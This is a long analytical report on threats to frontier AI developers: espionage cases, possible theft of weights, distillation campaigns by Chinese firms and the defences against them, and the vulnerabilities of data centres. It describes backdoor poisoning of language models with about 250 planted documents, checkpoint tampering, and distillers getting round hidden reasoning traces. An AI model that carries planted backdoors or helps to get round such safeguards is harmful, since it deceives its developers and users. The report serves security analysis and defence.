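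On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that he intended or knew that China's government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge upheld the trade-secret convictions. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but Ding received one year minus a day, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

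In October, while Ding was appealing, the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions cover five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). As a decision by the American government, they add nothing to the court's findings on Beijing's role.

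Unless the appeal succeeds, the case shows that one employee could copy sensitive AI material for eleven months at one of the world's most experienced technology companies. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and a trained spy would presumably have left less evidence.

### The OpenAI case

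On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) gives the FBI's account. Security footage showed an engineer near the room about six times in September, although he was not authorised to use it. OpenAI then added a camera, which recorded him entering and checking behind the television. The complaint also alleges that he had searched for details of the company's meeting rooms and calendars and left a second recorder in an unattended bag.

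Police arrested the engineer on 9 October on a charge of intercepting conversations, and OpenAI fired him. He has pleaded not guilty, according to RIA Novosti's *Подозреваемый в прослушке офиса OpenAI в США не признает себя виновным* (2026), which cites CNBC. The complaint does not explain why he wanted the recordings, and prosecutors do not have to show that he was working for a government to prove the charge.

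OpenAI reported no sign that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. But if the allegations are true, a conference room was a sensible target for someone seeking research secrets. People may discuss things there that they never write down, and encrypting the weights would not have protected those conversations.

### Has a state stolen a frontier model?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights, but weights have leaked without any known state espionage. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cites a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

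In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation from American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation does not involve taking the weights.

Perhaps states have stolen little, because finished models lose their value quickly and getting caught can have serious consequences. Chinese companies would also have less reason to distil American models if they already had the weights. But an intelligence agency might steal a model for its own hackers and never share it with a company, in which case the distillation would not show whether the theft took place.

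States may have stolen models without anyone discovering or disclosing the thefts. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft can be hard to notice. The most persistent intruders usually go undiscovered for years, and weights have been worth stealing for only a short time. A developer that discovered a theft might keep quiet to protect its reputation or because investigators had asked it to. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

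A short calculation shows how little the silence can settle. Let p be the chance, before considering the silence, that a state has stolen a frontier model, and let d be the chance that such a theft would have become public by now. Given that none has, the chance of a theft becomes:

**p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)**

Suppose that, before considering the lack of public reports, the chance that a theft has occurred is 50 per cent. If four in five thefts would have come to light, the lack of reports lowers that chance to about 17 per cent. If only one in ten would have, the chance is still about 47 per cent. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies has a good estimate of how likely a theft is to come to light, but what RAND's experts said suggests the likelihood is low for thefts by the most capable states.

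The lack of reported thefts is better evidence that no one has stolen a model and then sold it, posted it online or used it in a public service, because the victim would have had a chance to recognise it. It is much weaker evidence against a state keeping a stolen model on a few dozen chips in a closed building. A defector, an indictment or a later leak from the agency responsible could reveal such a theft, perhaps long after the model was obsolete.

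## How much can a rival copy by questioning a model?

A rival can learn from a model without a break-in, by asking it questions and training another model on the answers. This practice, called distillation, has probably helped Chinese developers catch up in particular skills such as coding. It cannot replace the rest of the work of building a model, and it is unclear from the public evidence how much of China's progress is due to it.

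### Teacher and student

The model that answers is called the "teacher", and the model trained on its answers is called the "student". AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

A student learns fastest from the teacher's probabilities. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives "because" 60 per cent, "since" 30 per cent and "as" 10 per cent. If p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x and q(x) is the student's, training on the full list reduces this sum over all tokens:

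**L = −Σ p(x) × log q(x)**

The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. A student that sees only the text knows which token the teacher wrote, but not how likely the others were. If that token is t, training reduces:

**L = −log q(t)**

The second formula, averaged over many answers to the same question, equals the first, so training on text moves the student towards the same target, but more slowly. Measuring the 60 per cent to within about 5 points would take about a hundred answers.

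AI companies generally sell the text their models produce but withhold the full probabilities behind each word. Text is still enough to teach a student model reasoning and agent tasks, where finding a series of steps that works matters more than the exact odds of each word. A worked solution shows the student which steps to take, and the student's developer can check the final answer or run the code and discard the failures. The student has already learned language and general knowledge in pre-training, so a modest number of good examples can change how it uses them.

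Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small project of this kind in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. The researchers also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

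A teacher model can also score the student model's attempts, which supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning, or write thousands of new tasks for the student to train on.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes proxy services that resell access and spread the requests over many accounts, replacing any that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

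Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and the metadata sent with each request. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the company was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

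In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Main targets | Tokens, if each exchange yielded 2,000 |
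|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading | 0.3 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, vision | 6.8 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | 26 billion |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering, long tasks | 58 billion |

OpenAI made similar accusations against Chinese developers early in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But in July, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on GPT systems, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

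The US government joined the accusations with a White House memorandum in April. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the broadest official accusation in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation, adding StepFun and Z.ai to the four companies Anthropic had named. They said the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

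The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1. This cannot be right as written, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1.

Anthropic's counts also call for some caution. They are the company's own allegations, and nobody has independently verified them, as the American think tank SCSP notes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls against China. Some of the exchanges may have had nothing to do with training, since proxy networks mix in requests from unrelated customers, and the three agencies say MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own programming. Still, Anthropic's account is specific, and the government's accusations are consistent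 with it, although the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' data.

China's Commerce Ministry called the September accusations groundless. A spokesperson said distillation was a neutral technique that developers use around the world, including in the United States, and promised countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The accused developers DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai) and Moonshot seem more interested in showing their own routes to better models than in answering the charge directly, according to a Chinese analysis from Huxiu, *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026).

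### How much data is that?

If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, all the exchanges Anthropic alleges would total about 91 billion tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the combined total from four companies would be less than 0.3 per cent of its pre-training data. Even if the exchanges were ten times as long, they could not replace pre-training.

Post-training needs far less data than pre-training, so the same numbers are large by comparison. DeepSeek used only 5,000 chip-hours to post-train V3. At its pre-training speed, the cluster could have processed about 28 billion tokens in that time, roughly what MiniMax allegedly collected. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are far fewer than Alibaba's, but still 30 times the number of answers the Shanghai researchers selected.

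The answers are also cheap. At $15 per million tokens, the price Moonshot charges for Kimi K3's output, Alibaba's 58 billion tokens would cost less than $900,000. American models may charge several times as much, but even then the answers would cost far less than the research that produced the model being copied.

### What else explains Chinese progress?

An American official quoted by AsiaOne said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular developer.

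The timing does not fit well with Washington's explanation. By SCSP's approximate reading of the Epoch Capabilities Index chart, the American lead shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before or near the start of the campaigns that the US agencies describe, and the gap widened during them. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have widened more without distillation.

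There is also plenty of evidence of independent engineering. Moonshot would not have got its new attention design, or the software that keeps its chips busy, from Claude's answers. Its researchers concluded that quick gains from longer reasoning had hidden underinvestment in pre-training, so they made K3 much larger. Huxiu calls this a correction to the company's earlier strategy of catching up through distillation and reinforcement learning. Zhipu instead improved GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 by giving the same base model more reinforcement learning on longer and more varied tasks.

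Neither example rules out distillation, because a large base model can still learn from a teacher model afterwards. ByteDance is a better comparison. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models that year and accepted slower progress as a result. If that report is accurate, distillation saves time, but a Chinese developer can build widely used models without it.

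### Where the teacher won't answer

A rival can't copy answers that a model refuses to give. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with hacking, so answers collected from Claude would include few good examples of it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain why K3 does much worse on hacking than on general tests. The British and American government institutes that ran the hacking tests switched off the American models' safeguards, which revealed abilities that a rival could hardly have reached through the public service.

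This is a reasonable argument, but other explanations fit too. Hard tests spread models further apart than easy ones do, and the hacking tests include some very hard tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which no safeguard blocks. Testing ByteDance's models would help, because if a developer that does not distil lags just as far behind in hacking, withheld answers are probably not the main cause.

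### Theft, breach of terms or competition?

Distillation itself is not illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competing models, so a customer who does this may be breaking a contract. Using false identities to get around a ban on Chinese customers is more serious, but the customer still gets only the answers anyone else would get, not the model's weights.

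Washington tries to distinguish acceptable distillation from theft by scale and deception. Kratsios called ordinary distillation vital to open innovation but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" aimed at stealing American technology, Axios reports. Size alone is a poor test of theft, since a company can buy a million answers openly. SCSP instead emphasises whether the distillation was authorised. That test is easier to defend, although it lets the model's owner decide what is allowed.

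Chinese critics see the campaign as protectionism. Fudan University researchers describe it as a new round of technology controls that reveals American unease about Chinese open-source models. According to an American official cited by AsiaOne, Chinese officials at talks in Chengdu in July defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments.

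Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in Fortune that American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation when Anthropic complained about Alibaba.

### Defences and their cost to honest users

Banning suspicious accounts one at a time does little. Alibaba's alleged exchanges averaged about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could match. Developers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing, or thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill. They also check identities more strictly. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups because fraudsters often pose as these customers. As a result, genuine students and small companies have to prove who they are.

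Detection also produces false alarms. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 90 per cent of distillers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everyone else. Out of a million accounts, it would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 others, so about eleven in twelve flagged accounts would belong to honest users.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that they are less useful for training. A customer banned by mistake can at least complain, but one who is wrongly suspected and given worse answers may never find out, and could use them in a medical or engineering project. Companies can limit the harm by requiring stronger evidence before they alter anything, but they will then miss more distillers.

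Another defence is to hide the model's reasoning trace, the working it writes before its final answer, or to show only a summary. This deprives distillers of some of the best training material, but it also makes it harder for honest users to see where an answer went wrong. Distillers have looked for ways around it. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Legitimate users, such as a teacher preparing a lesson, might ask for much the same thing.

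*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that developers can bypass all these checks by buying conversations that other people have already had with a model, which is hard to stop. Companies could spot more campaigns by sharing information, but Just Security reports that uncertainty about antitrust law has limited what American rivals share.

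### Washington's measures and their effects

In its April memorandum, the White House promised to share intelligence with AI companies and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify those responsible, require a public list of them, and allow the president to freeze their property. Just Security warns that sanctions could also burden American cloud companies and raise difficult questions for firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

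The administration has been slower to punish anyone. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June an interagency panel had approved adding the firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the White House held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and blacklisting were "on the table". The September advisory recommended defences but imposed no penalties.

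The companies' own defences seem to be having more effect. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to one unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the source is right, Z.ai was relying on distillation, at least in part, to meet its schedule. It still released GLM-5.4 that month, using a new design that it says lets a 750-billion-parameter model match others three or four times its size. The same report says Moonshot's gap between major releases could double to a year or more, but attributes that to the possible loss of overseas computing power.

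Other developers have switched to distilling models from different companies. Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* describes many Chinese developers doing the same with Gemini. If only some leading companies adopt a defence, distillers can therefore still use the best of the remaining models, which may be only slightly worse than the best overall.

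If every leading company blocked distillation, stealing weights would become more attractive, because a rival that can buy a model's answers for a few million dollars has less reason to risk a break-in. Stolen weights offer everything distillation does, and they also let the thief read the full probabilities, ask unlimited questions and train away the refusals.

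## How could a data centre be disabled or corrupted?

An attacker can sabotage a rival's AI without a copy of its weights. A large AI site stops when it loses electricity, cooling or its network, and much of the equipment that supplies them is outdoors or belongs to other companies. An attacker could also corrupt a model during training while the site keeps running, and the developer could waste months before noticing.

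### What a site depends on

Almost everything important in a data centre has a backup, usually designed to handle a single accident. The recovery times in the table are rough because they depend on what suppliers have in stock.

| Dependency | Effect of failure | Usual backup | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection and transformers | Batteries last for minutes, then generators start or the site goes dark | Second grid feed, spare transformer, generators | Hours for a line, up to four years for a new large transformer |
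| Cooling | Chips slow down, then switch themselves off | Spare pumps and chillers | Days for a pump, months for a large chiller |
| Building controls | Wrong temperatures, false alarms, locked doors | Staff working the equipment by hand | Hours, or longer after physical damage |
| Management network | Administrators cannot monitor or restart servers | Separate network, staff on site | Hours to days, or weeks if circuit boards need replacing |
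| Fibre links | Users lose the service, and training spread over several sites stalls | Second cable route | Hours to days |

Transformers lower the grid's high voltage to a level the site can use, and manufacturers build the largest ones to order. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, put the wait for a large transformer at 80 to 210 weeks in 2024. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) counts transformer shortages among the main constraints on American computing.

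Repair can be much faster than replacement. In April 2013 gunmen shot and disabled 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California, shortly after someone cut fibre-optic cables nearby. The utility avoided a large blackout by rerouting power, and had the substation working again in 27 days. Rerouting would be harder for a gigawatt campus, because few other lines have enough spare capacity for a load the size of a city.

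When many data centres switch to backup power at once, they can destabilise the grid. In July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to their own supplies almost simultaneously. The grid suddenly lost 1,500 megawatts of demand, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment, so a bigger drop could have shut down power stations.

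A cooling failure leaves very little time to react. Suppose a rack draws 100 kilowatts and its share of the coolant is 100 kilograms of water. If the water keeps circulating but nothing removes its heat, the time it takes to warm by 20 degrees is:

**t = (mass × heat capacity × temperature rise) ÷ power = (100 × 4,200 × 20) ÷ 100,000 = 84 seconds**

Tanks of chilled water can provide cooling for a few more minutes. The chips then shut down automatically to prevent damage, so the usual result is downtime rather than ruined hardware. In November 2025 a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago halted trading on CME, the world's largest futures exchange, for about ten hours.

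Programmable logic controllers, which are small industrial computers, run the pumps, valves and chillers that cool a data centre. An intruder who fed them false temperature readings could make them reduce cooling when the chips needed more. Fire suppression systems can also damage equipment. In 2016 a fire drill at ING's data centre in Bucharest released gas so loudly that the vibration damaged hard disks, and the bank's cash machines stopped working for hours.

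Attackers could reach every server in the building through the management network. Each server has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that monitors temperature and faults and lets administrators restart the machine remotely. It works even when the server is off. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), the Taiwanese company ASPEED makes about 70 per cent of the world's BMC chips. Spare servers don't protect a data centre against a flaw in a part that all its servers share. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed a flaw in widely used BMC software as one that hackers were already exploiting.

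Losing the network can also slow the repair. In October 2021 a faulty maintenance command cut Facebook's data centres off from one another and from the internet for about six hours. The outage also disabled the tools engineers would have used to fix it, so the company had to send people to the data centres.

Crews can usually repair a cut fibre cable within a day or so, and a second cable helps only if it runs through a different trench. Cutting a site's outside links need not interrupt a training run that fits inside one campus, but it would stall a run spread over several. Former cyber operators told Harris and Harris that states can attack even private fibre between sites, using methods that are not public.

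### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

Iran's drone strikes on data centres are the clearest evidence of what a physical attack can do. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* recounts that, after an American and Israeli attack in February 2026, Iran retaliated with missiles and drones across the Middle East. Fortune (2026) reported that drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates in early March, and that another drone landed near a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water from firefighting did further damage.

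AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres separate enough that a fire or power cut in one should leave the others running. The UAE region has three. If accidents put each zone out of action for 0.1 per cent of the time, or about nine hours a year, and they happen independently, the share of time when at least two are down together is about:

**3 × 0.001² = 0.000003**

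That is a minute and a half a year. But the calculation doesn't hold when an attacker chooses the targets. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones at once, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, and customers whose recovery plans relied on the remaining zones lost core services. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* calls the damage moderate but the disruption extensive, affecting everything from banking to consumer services.

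Recovery has been slow. At the end of April, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected restoration to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 15 September, the company said it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to Haranas's *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). Most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach.

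These were ordinary cloud sites. A frontier developer could easily back up its weights in another country, but to move a training run it would also need tens of thousands of free chips elsewhere. The head of one Amazon partner company stressed to Haranas that computing capacity is scarce. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for more data centres partly to provide that redundancy.

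Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. CSIS reports that a strike on 11 March also hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah. These attacks happened during open war, so they are good evidence of how long a damaged site stays down, but weak evidence that China or the United States would attack a data centre in peacetime.

### The Gladstone report

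Eleven months before the Gulf strikes, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, warned that cheap attacks could disable AI data centres for months. For their year-long study, they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, laboratory researchers and data centre builders. In November 2024 they toured a working AI data centre with a team of former special forces operators, who looked for ways to attack it.

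Harris and Harris's best-known finding is that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion site out of action for more than six months. This finding combines the judgements of two people. A former operator estimated the cost of destroying one key component, and the site's head of security, asked how long repairs would take, answered, "A year? Six months at least." Harris and Harris add that many critical components are on back-order for years.

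They told TIME that all of today's leading AI data centres were vulnerable to such sabotage and to theft, and that sites under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate, probably were too. Edouard Harris warned in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that dozens of sites might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary security level.

Readers cannot check the main finding because Harris and Harris blacked out the component, the method and much of the reasoning, and even randomised the length of the redactions. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it prevents outside engineers from judging whether a second feed or a spare part would shorten the outage. Nobody carried out the attack, and Harris and Harris describe only one site tour in detail. They were also arguing for urgent government action, and many of the people they interviewed found weaknesses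 for a living.

The claim about every site is very likely true if it means that no commercial data centre could withstand every attack by a major state, and RAND reached a similar view about protecting weights. The evidence doesn't support the claim if it means that anyone with $30,000 could shut down any site for half a year, because Harris and Harris themselves report that simple, cheap additions would block the lowest-cost versions of the attack. The Gulf outages do make their estimate of repair time more believable.

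### Hackers waiting inside American infrastructure

A state could also prepare its attack years ahead by breaking into the companies that supply a data centre. *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory from CISA, NSA and the FBI, is the main official account of this kind of preparation. It describes a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon. The agencies confirmed intrusions at several organisations, mainly in communications, energy, water and transport, and data centres buy from at least the first three of these industries.

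The group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. It rarely installed malicious software, which security programs might detect. Instead, it used stolen administrator passwords and tools already on the machines, and it came back for new passwords as old ones expired. In one case it probably copied the victim's password database from three servers over four years.

The agencies concluded with high confidence that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis, because the hackers collected passwords and studied the networks but did little ordinary spying. Their access could have let them tamper with the air conditioning in server rooms or disrupt energy and water controls. In one confirmed case, they had reached one control system and could have moved to a second.

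This is still an inference about intentions, since the hackers had not used the access to break anything. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that Microsoft had reached a similar conclusion in May 2023 with only medium confidence. American intelligence agencies still hold this view. In March 2026, Director of National Intelligence Gabbard told Congress that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea would keep breaking into critical infrastructure, partly to "create options for future disruption" (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*).

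A former CISA director said in 2024 that the agency had found the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon in several sectors and removed it, but researchers keep finding Chinese hackers deep in American systems, according to The Record's *New CISA initiative aims for critical infrastructure to operate offline during cyberattacks*. CISA now tells operators to plan as if an enemy will have some access to their control networks in a conflict, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

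The events of late 2026 support the researchers' view. In August, American authorities disrupted a separate China-backed campaign that had used hijacked internet-connected devices against key sectors and federal agencies for years. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) gives no sign that the campaign was aimed at AI. In October, researchers exposed Silent Train, a new Volt Typhoon system that hid the group's traffic behind a constantly changing set of hijacked devices. The group had used it to enter hundreds of critical infrastructure networks, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026). *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the operation had lasted three years and that, according to unnamed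 sources, it had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

Beijing denies responsibility for Volt Typhoon, but the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan.

China makes similar accusations. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security alleged that the NSA had spent years attacking the centre that keeps the country's official time, which power grids and communications networks depend on. This allegation is as hard to verify as some of those made by the United States. However, The New York Times reported in 2019 that American operators had placed malware in Russia's power grid.

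### Foreign parts and unknown neighbours

A state that can give orders to the supplier does not need to break in. Collins and Bronk (2025), in *AI Geoeconomics*, quote Simeon Gilding, who used to run offensive cyber missions for Australia's signals intelligence agency. His team asked what it could do if it had China's legal power to direct a company that sold 5G equipment. They concluded that they could do a great deal without anyone knowing, and that by the time anyone found out, it would be too late to replace the equipment.

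Harris and Harris apply this to AI sites. They write that most American transformer substations contain Chinese-made components, as do many generators and backup power supplies. This dependence on Chinese parts is well established. They also state as fact that some Chinese transformers have contained hidden electronics, but such back doors remain an allegation. The source they link to is a news story from the broadcaster CBN. American officials seized a Chinese transformer for examination in 2019 and have never published what they found.

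China could also do harm by delivering late. Harris and Harris expect it to put its own projects first without announcing a policy. American buyers would see only longer waits, which would be almost impossible to tell apart from an ordinary shortage.

In a colocation data centre, companies rent racks in the same building and share its power, cooling and network connections. Many do not know who the other tenants are. Shah and Feldman (2026) warn in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that an American company might be training a model one rack away from a Chinese tenant subject to Beijing's intelligence laws. Another tenant, or a contractor sent to swap a server, could plant a listening device or replace a part with an altered one. Software flaws have sometimes let one tenant see into another's systems or disrupt them.

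Colocation accounts for more than 90 per cent of public data centres but only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. The largest training sites mostly belong to one company or have a single tenant, so the danger of tampering by another tenant is greater for smaller developers and for the many sites that run finished models. Shah and Feldman describe no case of a tenant tampering with an AI company's machines.

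The risk from neighbouring tenants is greater abroad, where American regulators have no jurisdiction. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are building in the same parts of Southeast Asia where American firms are looking for space. Almost no data-centre space there is vacant, and landlords seldom say who the other tenants are. Chinese and American companies have equal reason to worry about each other as neighbours. A foreign site may also be closer to a war in which the tenant has no part, as it was for Amazon's customers in the Gulf.

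### Spoiling a model without stopping the site

ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, distinguishes attacks that take AI systems offline from hidden malicious code that spreads while the systems seem to perform well. For a training run, the hidden kind can cost far more. After a crash, a run restarts from its latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. On 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour, losing half an hour of work costs $100,000. If somebody corrupts the run on day 20 and the developer finds out on day 80, all the work in between is suspect:

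**100,000 chips × $2 × 24 hours × 60 days = $288 million**

Researchers have studied altered training data more than any other method. In 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text containing planted documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase. About 250 planted documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. In 2023 another team, led by Nicholas Carlini, calculated that it could have altered 0.01 per cent of a widely used image dataset for $60.

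Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and frontier models are far larger than 13 billion parameters. Developers also filter their data, and later training may remove what the planted documents taught. These experiments show that a small amount of bad data can plant a specific fault, but making a frontier model worse overall would probably take much more.

An intruder who could reach the storage system might alter a checkpoint directly. A developer can catch this by recording a digital fingerprint of each file when the program saves it and checking the file against it later. But this check will miss a checkpoint that was already corrupt when it was saved, because its fingerprint will still match. Checkpoints are several times the size of the weights alone, and a developer that deletes old ones to save space may have no clean copy left.

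Unreliable chips already spoil calculations by accident. While training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours. It traced about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Six were cases of silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error. With so many accidental faults, a few more caused by a saboteur could easily be mistaken for the effects of a bad batch of chips.

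University of Toronto researchers caused such errors on purpose in 2025. Their program ran on the same Nvidia A6000 GPU as another user's model and changed single bits in that user's part of the memory. Changing one bit cut an image model's accuracy from 80 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Error correction, which the GPU's owner can switch on, blocks the attack.

The closest thing to a real case of training sabotage happened at the Chinese company ByteDance, which said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. ByteDance said that its commercial models were unharmed and that reports of 8,000 affected chips and tens of millions of dollars in losses were seriously exaggerated. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million).

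There appears to be no public case of a state corrupting a frontier model through its data, checkpoints or chips, and such attacks have been shown only in research. Stuxnet proved that a state can damage machines while their operators see normal readings. Sabotage of a new model could be even harder to detect because nobody knows exactly how well the model should perform, whereas a centrifuge has a known correct speed. If a model performed slightly worse than hoped, its developer would probably blame the design or the data mix long before suspecting sabotage, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

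### Which weaknesses do Chinese sites share?

Chinese sites have nearly all the same weak points. The cooling units that Cottier and Bye counted at Horinger stand on open roofs, where a drone could reach them. A failure of Inner Mongolia's grid could affect both Horinger and the Ulanqab campus. Huawei also makes up for slower chips by linking more of them, which adds many more parts that can fail. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips with 6,912 optical modules, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

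China can replace electrical equipment more easily than the United States can because it makes so much of it. Export controls make chips harder for China to replace, and smuggled chips come without the maker's support. In July 2025, Reuters found about a dozen small Chinese firms repairing banned Nvidia chips.

Smuggled hardware also passes through many intermediaries. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might be diverted to China. An agency that can hide a tracker in a server could presumably hide something more harmful. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia that summer over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied this and the regulators published no proof, so the public evidence is about as weak as it is for the Chinese transformers.

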